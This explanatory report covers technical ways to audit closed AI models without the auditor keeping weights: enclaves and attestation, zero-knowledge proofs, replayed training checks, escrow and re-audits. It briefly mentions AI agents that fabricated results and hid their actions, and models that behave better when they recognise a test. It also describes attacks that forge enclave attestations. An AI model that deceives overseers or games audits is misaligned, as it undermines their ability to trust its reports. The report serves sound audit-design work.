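A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor, is meant to let a neutral host run an audit without being able to read or steal the model. The developer sends in its weights, the auditor sends in its tests, and only the agreed results come out. The auditor then has no copy of the model to delete, and the developer hasn't seen the tests. Cryptographic proofs could check a result without special hardware, but they are still far too slow for large models.

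### Hashes, enclaves and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file, from a one-page letter to 140 gigabytes of model weights, into a code of 64 characters. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the weights, so a developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the model. But a hash can't show that two models are similar, because even slight fine-tuning changes it completely.

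An enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who runs the machine or removes its memory should find only scrambled data.

Before sending secrets to an enclave, an outsider needs to know what program is running there. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip, and the hardware uses this key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. The signed statement is an attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as:

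σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(Hash(*code*), *nonce*)

Here *sk* is the chip's secret key, and the nonce is a random number the outsider has just chosen. The nonce stops the machine's owner from reusing an old attestation after changing the software. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hash with the one they expect.

A matching hash is reassuring only if the auditor knows what the program does. Ideally, the source code is public, and anyone can rebuild the program from it and get the same hash. A specialist can then read the code to check, for example, that it never sends the auditor's questions to the developer. The lowest layers of software on the chip are secret, so users still have to trust Intel or AMD for those.

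### One audit, step by step

Suppose a government institute has 1,000 secret questions that test whether a closed model would help someone make a chemical weapon. An audit could combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with a similar one from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*:

1. The developer and the institute agree on the programs that will run the model and score its answers, and on who will receive which results.
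2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch the enclave off but can't see inside.
3. Both request an attestation and check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends its weights and the institute sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave hashes the weights and the questions, runs the test and calculates the score.
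6. The enclave releases the score with a signed statement that ties it to those hashes. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

| Who | What they learn | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The institute's scoring method, except for any parts it hides, and the score if the agreement allows | The questions and the model's answers |
| Institute | The score and the hash of the weights | The weights |
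| Machine's operator | How long the job ran and roughly how much data went in and out | The weights, questions and answers |
| Public | Whatever the two sides publish, such as the score and the hashes | Everything else |

The enclave protects secrets only as well as the agreed programs do. A dishonest institute could submit a scoring program that copies the weights into its "results", so each side has to approve the other's code. Because this review could reveal trade secrets in the code, Trask and colleagues let each side black out sensitive lines, while software checks that the hidden lines use only approved operations that can't send data anywhere, such as adding lists of numbers. The two sides still need to limit the size of the results, as with remote execution on ordinary machines.

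### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, set six security goals for such a system:

- **Model verifiability:** the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** the result is tied to an approved version of the tests.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights and the test data both stay secret.
- **Transparency:** the hashes and the instructions for building the software are public.
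- **Statelessness:** each session starts with empty memory, so nothing from one session carries over to the next.
- **Output verifiability:** a later user can confirm that a reply came from the audited model.

For the last goal, the developer would also have to serve its customers from an enclave. That enclave would check the model's hash against the published audit and shut down if they differed. Each reply would come with a signed statement that the customer could show to a regulator if the model misbehaved.

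The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (whether a model gives toxic replies). They repeated the tests on an ordinary processor and, with the uncompressed model, on a GPU.

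| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. Generating 500 replies of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. But the enclave ran only 10% slower than the ordinary processor, so most of the delay came from not having a GPU.

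Compression is a more serious problem for an audit. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the full one, partly because of the compression. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer deploy the full model after an audit of the compressed version, with an attestation that the compressed version was made from the full model. That attestation can't show that the two behave alike. Testing a weaker copy could falsely reassure auditors about whether the full model can help make a weapon.

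### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tested an enclave on a GPU, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither Anthropic nor the institute used real secrets. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computers ran for 71 seconds, and most of the rest was spent agreeing on what to run.

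Enclave tests moved to real secrets in 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, in an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had been given these prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

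OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the replies. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies. The enclave therefore removed the need for a copy of the weights, but AVERI would still have to store or delete the transcripts.

The pilot gave Google's secrets stronger protection than the evaluators'. Google owned the model and the cloud that hosted it, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. AVERI therefore had to trust Google, to some extent, not to make a determined effort to read the prompts.

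Accidental training on test questions is a more common worry, and the pilot was better suited to preventing it. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. An enclave keeps the questions out of the company's logs, so nobody can train on them by accident.

Gemini's weights never left Google's cloud, so the pilot didn't show whether a developer would load its best model into an enclave on someone else's machine. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works but not evidence about Gemini's safety. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a collaboration with OpenMined to run AI evaluations with the same software.

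### What confidential GPUs cost

The newest GPUs can join an enclave, and encryption protects the data that moves between chips. The table shows how much this protection reduced the amount of text that models produced per second.

| Test | GPUs | Model and number of parameters | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 17% |
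| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One Nvidia B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% for long replies, 14% for short ones |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Eight B200s | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 2–11%, depending on the length of the prompt |

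The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). It reports the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed, while the table always divides by the normal speed. The other figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the slowdown is small, but they also published the bad results from standard software. An auditor should probably plan for a 10% to 20% loss of speed unless a specialist has tuned the system. A test with one-word answers could be at the upper end, since short replies are slowed most. Even a 40% loss would matter little for an audit that takes a few hours.

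**Size** is a tighter limit than speed. Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 730-billion-parameter model would fill it and leave no room for the model's working data. Storing each parameter in one byte would roughly double the number that fit. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and will need several linked machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure linked machines, but they expect linking to be harder in confidential mode.

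**Reading activations** should be possible, because the program that runs the model inside the enclave can also record its internal numbers. The lie-detection experiment described earlier would produce about 9.6 gigabytes of activations. Moving them from a B200 GPU to the main processor would take about a second at the roughly 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured between the two. The enclave could then release only compressed summaries. Nvidia turns off its GPU profiling tools in confidential mode, but an auditor doesn't need them to record activations.

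Confidential mode may slow a model more when evaluators record its activations than in ordinary use. Much of the adapted software's speed comes from bundling hundreds of small operations into one command, but some tools for studying activations need to interrupt the model between operations. In a simplified test, confidential mode added only 4% to the running time when the operations were bundled, but made the model take 2.4 times as long when each ran separately. None of the pilots described here tried recording activations. Trask and colleagues still list activation probing among the tests for which evaluators need direct access to the weights. Fine-tuning looks more practical, since training on eight B200s was only 10% to 13% slower in confidential mode.

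### An auditor in a box

Some audits concern a company's records more than its model. For example, a developer might promise not to train on certain customers' conversations, and an auditor might want to check this without reading them. A 2026 proposal called "auditor in a box" would have an open AI model read the conversations inside an enclave.

The two sides write and sign a plan that specifies the records, the instructions to the model and the form of the answer. The developer then sends its encrypted records to the enclave, which runs the plan and releases only an answer in the agreed form, which could be a single yes or no. An evaluator working inside the company could design the check, set it to run weekly, and return occasionally to confirm that it still receives the right records. One yes-or-no answer a week reveals at most 52 bits a year, about as much information as a strong eight-character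 password and far less than a page of source code.

The model will make mistakes, and a one-word answer magnifies them. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, and the plan asks whether any of 5,000 records breaks the rule, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 99%

The answer would almost always be "yes", whatever the developer had done. The proposal therefore allows the developer to appeal by sending the enclave more evidence about a flagged record. The two sides could also agree to ignore a small number of flags.

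Using an open model lets both sides inspect the model that will read the records, but it also lets a dishonest developer practice on its own copy until it finds wording that makes the model miss a violation. The developer's secrets are at risk too. Duddu and He warn that a model's answers can reveal private records even when the enclave works perfectly. They trained models to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites revealing answers, which reduced the leaks to a negligible level in their tests. Allowing only "yes" or "no" answers is a simpler way to limit leaks, though it also tells the auditor less.

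The developer also chooses which records to send. An enclave can show that the model read a particular set of files, but not that the set was complete. To check that, an auditor would have to compare the files with a separate source, as METR did with agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI, or connect the enclave directly to the systems that create the records.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail, from October 2025, also works on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. Nvidia's protection for GPUs relies on those enclaves, and the TEE.fail researchers showed they could break its attestation too.

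The attack can expose secret signing keys, which an attacker can use to produce false attestations. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how a forged attestation for software that didn't exist passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. A remote auditor couldn't tell such an attestation from a real one.

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix this. They replied that they never designed their enclaves to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD plans no countermeasures and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. This limit is acceptable for customers of a large cloud, who mostly worry about hackers and careless administrators. It is a much bigger problem in an audit, where the owner of the machine may have a reason to cheat.

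If the developer owns the machine, its weights are no more exposed than before, but the auditor risks the developer reading the secret questions or forging an attestation that a cautious model took the test when another model did. If the auditor owns the machine, a skilled attacker in the auditor's building might be able to extract the weights, so the developer would need almost as much confidence in the auditor's physical security as if it had handed over a copy.

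A neutral data center would be safer for both the auditor and the developer, provided that neither side's staff could reach the machine alone. They could inspect the machine together beforehand, seal it, and watch it by camera during the test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several brands of enclave, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. But this would put the weights in more places, and a single broken enclave could leak them.

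These precautions would be excessive for a routine benchmark, where a developer would risk its reputation by cheating for a slightly better score. An enclave in the developer's building isn't enough on its own for a test that decides whether a company may release a model, or for one that checks an agreement between rival countries.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In an audit, the developer would publish a hash *h* of its weights. After the auditor sends a question *x* and receives an answer *y*, the developer would prove the following statement:

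"I know weights *w* such that Hash(*w*) = *h*, and running the model with *w* on *x* gives *y*."

The auditor can check the proof on its own computer without seeing *w*. A developer that used other weights or altered the answer would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof. Nobody has to trust Intel, AMD or the owner of the machine, so the hardware attacks of 2025 would not make the proof less reliable.

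A basic zero-knowledge proof can't keep the auditor's test questions secret from the developer, who must know them to run the model and construct the proof. An enclave can keep them secret. Other cryptographic methods can run the model on encrypted questions, but they require a lot of computation.

Cryptographic proofs are too slow for most language models. Bicakci (2026) concludes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that they still require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. The amount of computation also depends on the model's design, the length of the text and how the proof represents numbers. According to Duddu and He, running generative models with cryptographic protection, which includes zero-knowledge proofs, takes hundreds of seconds per token.

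At 200 seconds per token, a reply of 200 tokens would take about 11 hours. The GPU in the Cambridge experiment could generate a reply of that length in a second. A test with 500 such replies would take more than seven months, unless many computers shared the work.

An auditor could save time by asking for proofs of only some answers. The developer would first commit to all 500, and the auditor would then choose 50 at random. If the developer had altered 10% of the answers, the chance that all 50 were genuine would be about 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 0.5%. The proofs would still take more than three weeks at the same speed. Zero-knowledge proofs are more promising for small models, such as one that scores loan applications from a few dozen facts about each applicant.

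### Which audits suit these tools?

Enclaves are ready for fixed tests of models that fit on one machine, especially when the questions are secret and the result is a score. A regulator could use them to give ten developers the same dangerous-knowledge test without taking their weights or showing them the questions. Enclaves would also suit tests that an auditor repeats after every update, because the auditor and developer could reuse the approved code. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than the hardware does.

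Enclaves are poorly suited to investigations because, as with ordinary remote execution, each new program needs the other side's approval. If every approval took as long as the 28-minute process in 2024, testing ten ideas in succession would require almost five hours of joint meetings. The two sides could approve a more flexible tool in advance, such as one that lets the auditor type any prompt and choose which layers to record. But the more flexible the tool, the harder it would be for the developer to predict what might leave the enclave. Auditors would still need to visit the company to investigate what staff did.

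A valid attestation also doesn't show that the test was good. Bicakci writes that remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". If the questions are too easy, or if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the enclave will correctly calculate a misleading score. A zero-knowledge proof has the same weakness, since it shows only that particular weights produced a particular answer.

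Neither tool can show, from the audit alone, that customers are using the model that passed. To rule out a swap, the developer would have to serve customers from enclaves as well, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. With well-tuned software, that might use up only a few percent of the developer's computing capacity. The developer would also have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the weights, because even a minor update produces a new hash.

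## How can a finding be checked if the auditor kept no copy?

An auditor may keep only a score, a hash and some transcripts after an audit. If the developer later disputes the score, or an incident raises concern that the audit missed something, someone will have to check the finding even though the auditor has no copy of the model.

### The case for keeping a copy

Developers withdraw models quickly. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. An audit finding can easily outlast public access to the model it describes, and the developer may have changed the model several times before withdrawing it.

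Better tests may also become available after an audit. Sport has the best precedent, because anti-doping bodies store athletes' samples for years. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) describes how laboratories retested 2,727 stored samples from the London Games and found 73 violations, most of them involving steroids caught with a test that did not exist in 2012. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals. Laboratories have also found steroids in samples from the 2016 Rio Games that they had originally reported as negative. In January, the International Testing Agency (2026) announced that the Rio retests had produced ten positive results, mainly through newer methods. If the laboratories had kept only their original reports, nobody could have found these cases.

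Tests for AI models are probably less mature than drug tests were in 2012. A method invented in 2030 might reveal that a model from 2026 had a hidden objective. The discovery could still matter if the developer had trained later models on the 2026 model's outputs.

Investigators may need the original model after an incident too. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to find out, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. A transcript can't show this because it records only what the agent did.

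Keeping a copy could also make auditors more independent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may believe its future access depends on the result, even if its pay doesn't. An auditor with its own copy could defend an unwelcome finding without asking the developer for anything.

These are strong reasons for someone to keep the model, but weaker reasons for the auditor to do so. Anti-doping bodies hold the samples because an athlete could swap or destroy them, and nobody can duplicate a urine sample. A developer can copy its weights perfectly, and the auditor can use a hash to detect a swap. Stolen weights would also be more useful to a thief than a stolen urine sample. But a hash doesn't ensure that the developer keeps the file or lets anyone run it. Keeping a copy wouldn't make the auditor fully independent either, because it would still need the developer's goodwill to test the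 next model.

### Two reviews of Toyota's source code

In 2010, the US road safety regulator asked NASA whether faulty electronics could explain reports of Toyota cars accelerating on their own. NASA's software engineers spent four months on the 2005 Camry's code. They worked in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take away source code or design documents, according to the software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*. They encrypted their own tools and intermediate results to protect them from Toyota.

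NASA engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and found nothing that would open the throttle wide by itself. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) cautioned that this lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, left out that caution when he said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of the study, complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the agencies reached their conclusions.

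Another team gained access through the courts. Lawyers suing Toyota hired software engineer Michael Barr, whose team began reading the code in a secure room in Maryland in January 2012. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) says the team found what NASA had looked for, a software fault that could open the throttle without reliably triggering a fail-safe. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury decided that software defects had caused a crash that injured the driver and killed her passenger. It awarded $1.5 million for each victim, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

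The reviews reached different conclusions and differed in other ways. The table follows Barr's account in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides from that trial.

| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Code for the chip that monitors the main processor | Not provided | Reviewed |
| Most of the stack (memory for temporary data) that the program could use | 41%, a figure from Toyota | 94%, from the team's own analysis |
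| Hardware protection against memory errors | Told that it existed | Found none |

NASA had described its access to the design and source code as "unrestricted". If Barr is right, it did not know what was missing.

Barr was working for the plaintiffs, and the explanation of the crash remains disputed. Another software expert, who had read the trial materials but not Toyota's code, did not find it credible. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that NASA missed the cause.

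But the second review did not need a copy from NASA, because the code still existed and the lawsuit gave the experts access to it. A copy at NASA would have lacked the monitoring chip's program, which NASA never received. Toyota didn't have that program either, because its supplier, Denso, had written it. An AI developer may rely on another company's safety filter, so any duty to preserve an audited system should cover suppliers. Auditors should also record which facts they measured and which the developer told them, so that a later reviewer knows to check a figure like the 41% first.

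### Three kinds of check

Suppose an auditor reports that a model solved 62 of 100 hacking tasks. Someone who doubts this could read the evidence again, re-run the same test on the same version of the model, or test the claim by a new method.

| Check | What it requires | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the evidence again | Transcripts, scoring rules and the auditor's notes | A task scored as solved because the answer was in a file the model could read | An event missing from the transcripts |
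| Re-running the same test | The same model, tasks, tools and settings, and computers to run them | An invented or very lucky score | A flaw in the tasks themselves |
| Using a new method | Access to the model and a different test, such as attacks on a realistic network | Whether the model can hack systems unlike those in the tasks | Whether the original auditor reported the first test honestly |

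Reading the evidence takes the least work and doesn't require the model. It should usually come first, because repeating a test is of little use if the auditor scored it wrongly.

Reproducing a result usually means re-running the test, but a successful re-run can repeat the original mistake. If ten of the hacking tasks contain their own answers, the model will probably solve them again. The Olympic laboratories found more violations by using new methods on old samples. Barr's team read the code for longer and also tested faults in real cars.

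### Why are identical re-runs difficult?

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random. If it gives one word a 60% chance and another 40%, two runs can easily choose different words, and everything the model writes afterward may differ. An auditor can remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word, but the test may then be less like ordinary use.

Differences in rounding can still change the model's answer. Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU keeps more digits but adds many more numbers, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software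 and how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses.

The developer may also have changed the weights, the system prompt or a safety filter without telling anyone or changing the model's public name. A hash of the weights would reveal only a change to the weights, so the auditor needs hashes of the other parts too.

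Training can be repeated exactly under strict conditions. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every number matched. They used the same type of chip and the same software, with settings that force a fixed order of calculation. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed order and the record-keeping slowed training by 13% to 50%.

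### When is a close result good enough?

Most findings don't depend on identical replies. Suppose a re-run of the hacking test produces 58 solved tasks instead of 62. With *n* tasks in each run and success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

For these scores, it is:

√[(0.62 × 0.38)/100 + (0.58 × 0.42)/100] ≈ 0.069

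That is about 7 percentage points. The 4-point gap is smaller, so the results agree. By the usual statistical convention, the scores would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

A test as small as 100 tasks might also miss that a developer had made a model noticeably worse at hacking. Each run would need about 1,150 tasks to detect a gap of 4 points.

The formula is meant for runs on separate sets of tasks. If both runs used the same tasks, the auditor can learn more by comparing the results task by task. For example, the model might have solved 50 tasks both times, 12 only in the first run and 8 only in the second. The result changed on 20 tasks, and a split of 12 to 8 would be unremarkable in 20 coin tosses. An auditor who kept only the total scores couldn't make this comparison.

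A developer that repeats a test and doesn't see a rare behavior hasn't disproved the finding. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, the chance of not seeing it in another 1,000 runs is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. The original transcript may be the best evidence that the behavior happened at all.

Exact re-runs matter more when someone suspects that the auditor or developer altered a record. They are less useful when a rule depends on a single number. If a developer may release any model that solves fewer than 60 tasks, scores of 58 and 62 lead to opposite decisions even though the two results agree. Running more tasks and setting a margin around the threshold in advance would solve this better than an exact re-run.

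### What belongs in the audit record?

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors document their work well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the approach and verify the results. For a test of a model, a sufficient record would contain:

- hashes of the weights, the code that ran the model and the safety filters
- the settings, including the system prompt and how the model chose its words
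- every prompt, with the tools and files the model could use
- every output, including those from failed or abandoned runs
- the scoring rules, and the name and version of any AI model that applied them
- the plan for the test, and a log of every departure from it
- the developer's objections and the auditor's replies.

The auditor should write the plan before seeing any results. Otherwise it could decide afterward that 15 of the tasks the model failed were "broken" and leave them out, which would raise the score from 62 out of 100 to 62 out of 85, or 73%. The auditor may have a good reason to remove a task, and the log lets a reader judge that reason and recalculate the score.

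This record is much smaller than the model. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte at two bytes each. At four bytes per token, 3,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each would fill about 600 megabytes. The auditor should encrypt the transcripts, because they would fit on a memory stick that could easily be stolen.

The hash is useful only if it belongs to the model the auditor tested. If the developer emails the hash, it could send one for a different file and later produce that file for the re-run. The auditor should calculate the hash on the machine that runs the test, or rely on an enclave's attestation.

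**Transcripts can be wrong.** An agent may write that it ran a program when it didn't. METR documented incidents in which agents fabricated results and tried to hide what they had done. Auditors should therefore keep a separate log, made by the computer the agent works on and stored where the agent can't change it. They should also save the files the agent produced. If an agent claims to have broken into a test server, the server's log is better evidence than the agent's account.

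A complete record won't settle every dispute. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting developers correct factual errors before publication, and sending unresolved disputes to a separate process, such as arbitration, so that they don't delay the rest of the audit. An arbitrator could start with the record and order a re-run only if the dispute couldn't be resolved without one.

### Sealed records and selective replay

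Some claims are about training, which would take too long to repeat in full. The ReplayAudit experiments concern a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the company did the work. The company could skip steps, use the wrong settings or invent its records. Xia and colleagues check this as follows:

1. During training, the company records each step and regularly saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume from that point.
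2. At the end, it gives the auditor a seal, made of hashes that fix the whole set of records.
3. Only then does the auditor choose which steps to check, partly at random.
4. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the sealed records.

The seal stops the company from correcting its records after it learns which steps the auditor will check. The auditor can keep the seal and leave the large files with the company.

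In one test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three faults. The auditor's program selected ten steps to check, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. The company's record for that step showed no change in the model, but repeating the calculation produced one. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. The program stopped at the first fault it found, so it did not reach the other two, which separate checks caught.

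Random checks can easily miss a small amount of cheating. If 5 of 200 steps are false and the auditor picks 10, the chance of picking at least one false step is:

1 − (195/200 × 194/199 × … × 186/191) ≈ 23%

To improve this, Xia and colleagues used most of the checks on steps whose records looked unusual. When the company had used the wrong learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, the auditor needed 12 checks instead of 37 in one case and 6 instead of 20 in another. The median audit time fell by 49% and 67%, respectively. But when the company had skipped updates, the false steps didn't stand out, so the auditor needed 46 checks instead of 37 and the audit took 38% longer. The researchers calculated these numbers knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

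A passed audit shows only that the checked steps match the sealed records. If the developer trained on harmful data and recorded this accurately, the steps would still match. The auditor also has to see the checkpoints and training data while repeating the steps, so a developer that wants to protect them would need to host the check on its own premises or in an enclave.

Auditors could use the same method to check a long evaluation by sealing all the transcripts and re-running a random sample on the preserved model. For most evaluations, they would have to compare success rates rather than exact words.

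### Requiring the developer to preserve the model

The simplest substitute for an auditor's copy is to require the developer to preserve the version the auditor tested. The developer already has the files, so this doesn't give thieves a new organization to attack. Storage is also cheap. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a terabyte costs $240 a year.

One developer, Anthropic, has already promised to do part of this. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says it will preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The company's reasons include research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own, but the saved weights could also be used to check an audit.

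The commitment has gaps as an audit safeguard. It covers weights but doesn't mention the filters, system prompt or software that the auditor tested with them. Auditors often examine early checkpoints or versions without refusals, which Anthropic may never release or use widely. The commitment also doesn't give outsiders a right to run the saved models.

A saved model may also be hard to use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company kept that model available as an exception and has made no similar commitment for future models. An auditor who wanted to test another retired model would need Anthropic to load it onto suitable computers again. After several years, the original chips and software might be hard to find.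 A preservation duty should therefore cover the code and instructions for running the model, and require the developer to show occasionally that it can still run the model.

A duty also needs consequences. In ReplayAudit, a missing file counts as a failed check. Regulators could similarly let a critical finding stand if the developer disputes it but refuses a re-run or can't produce a file that matches the hash. If the finding was favorable, a developer that failed in either way would have to lose the right to rely on the audit. Otherwise, it could benefit from destroying a model that an auditor had wrongly cleared.

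### Escrow with a split key

A developer can still delete a file and accept the penalty. To guard against that, the developer could place an encrypted copy in escrow with an outside custodian, who would release it only under agreed conditions. The parties could split the key so that no single holder could unlock the copy.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the custodian the point at *x* = 1, where *y* is 10, gives the regulator the point at *x* = 2, where *y* is 13, and keeps the point at *x* = 3, where *y* is 16. Any two points determine the line, and the key is the value of *y* where *x* = 0. One point reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point. Real systems use enormous numbers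 and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

With this arrangement, the regulator and custodian could open the file if the developer refused, and the developer and custodian could open it if the regulator lost its share. The regulator couldn't run the model alone, so an intelligence service would find it harder to borrow the model.

Several details could make escrow fail:

- The developer might deposit the wrong file. When it makes the deposit, someone should decrypt the file on an isolated machine and compare its hash with the one in the audit record.
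- Whoever puts the key back together can copy the weights. The holders should do this only inside an enclave or on a guarded machine, and encrypt the file with a new key afterward.
- The regulator and custodian could agree to open the file without good reason. The contract could require a court or arbitrator to approve each release, and notify the developer first.

Escrow also leaves one more encrypted file for thieves to steal, along with two shares of the key. Escrow is safer than keeping an ordinary copy at the auditor's office but riskier than leaving the model only with the developer. It therefore makes most sense for a few models whose release depended on a disputed or especially important finding.

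### Giving a second auditor access

A second auditor can check the work without either auditor keeping the model. France has a similar service for research on confidential data. A secure data center called CASD lets approved researchers work with records they can't publish, and a nonprofit called cascad then checks whether their results can be reproduced.

CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes a procedure in which the researcher submits the paper, the computer code, and a list of the data and software the code uses. A cascad reviewer, accredited by France's committee on statistical secrecy, gets access to a virtual machine with the code and the confidential data. The reviewer runs the code and compares the results with the tables and figures in the paper. Access ends with the review, which should take at most four weeks. Cascad charges €500. CASD pays for the computing environment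 the first time a project uses the service and charges €2,000 for each later certification.

The service is small. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot. Each review takes place in a different secure environment from the original research. A certificate confirms that the code and data produce the published results, but not that the researcher chose a good method.

An AI version would need more money and computing power, but the steps could be similar. The second auditor would receive the first auditor's record, run the test on the preserved model and publish whether the results agreed. It should also be free to try a different test. The developer shouldn't choose the second auditor alone, because it could pick one that tends to be generous.

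The most important difference is who holds the confidential material. CASD keeps the data, so a researcher can't delete it to avoid being checked. An AI developer normally keeps its own model, so it could shut out a second auditor unless it had a duty to cooperate or the model was in escrow.

Certifying the original run of a test could make some reruns unnecessary. Transparency Certified proposes this for research with data that can't be published. An attestation from a secure enclave could certify an AI test in the same way.

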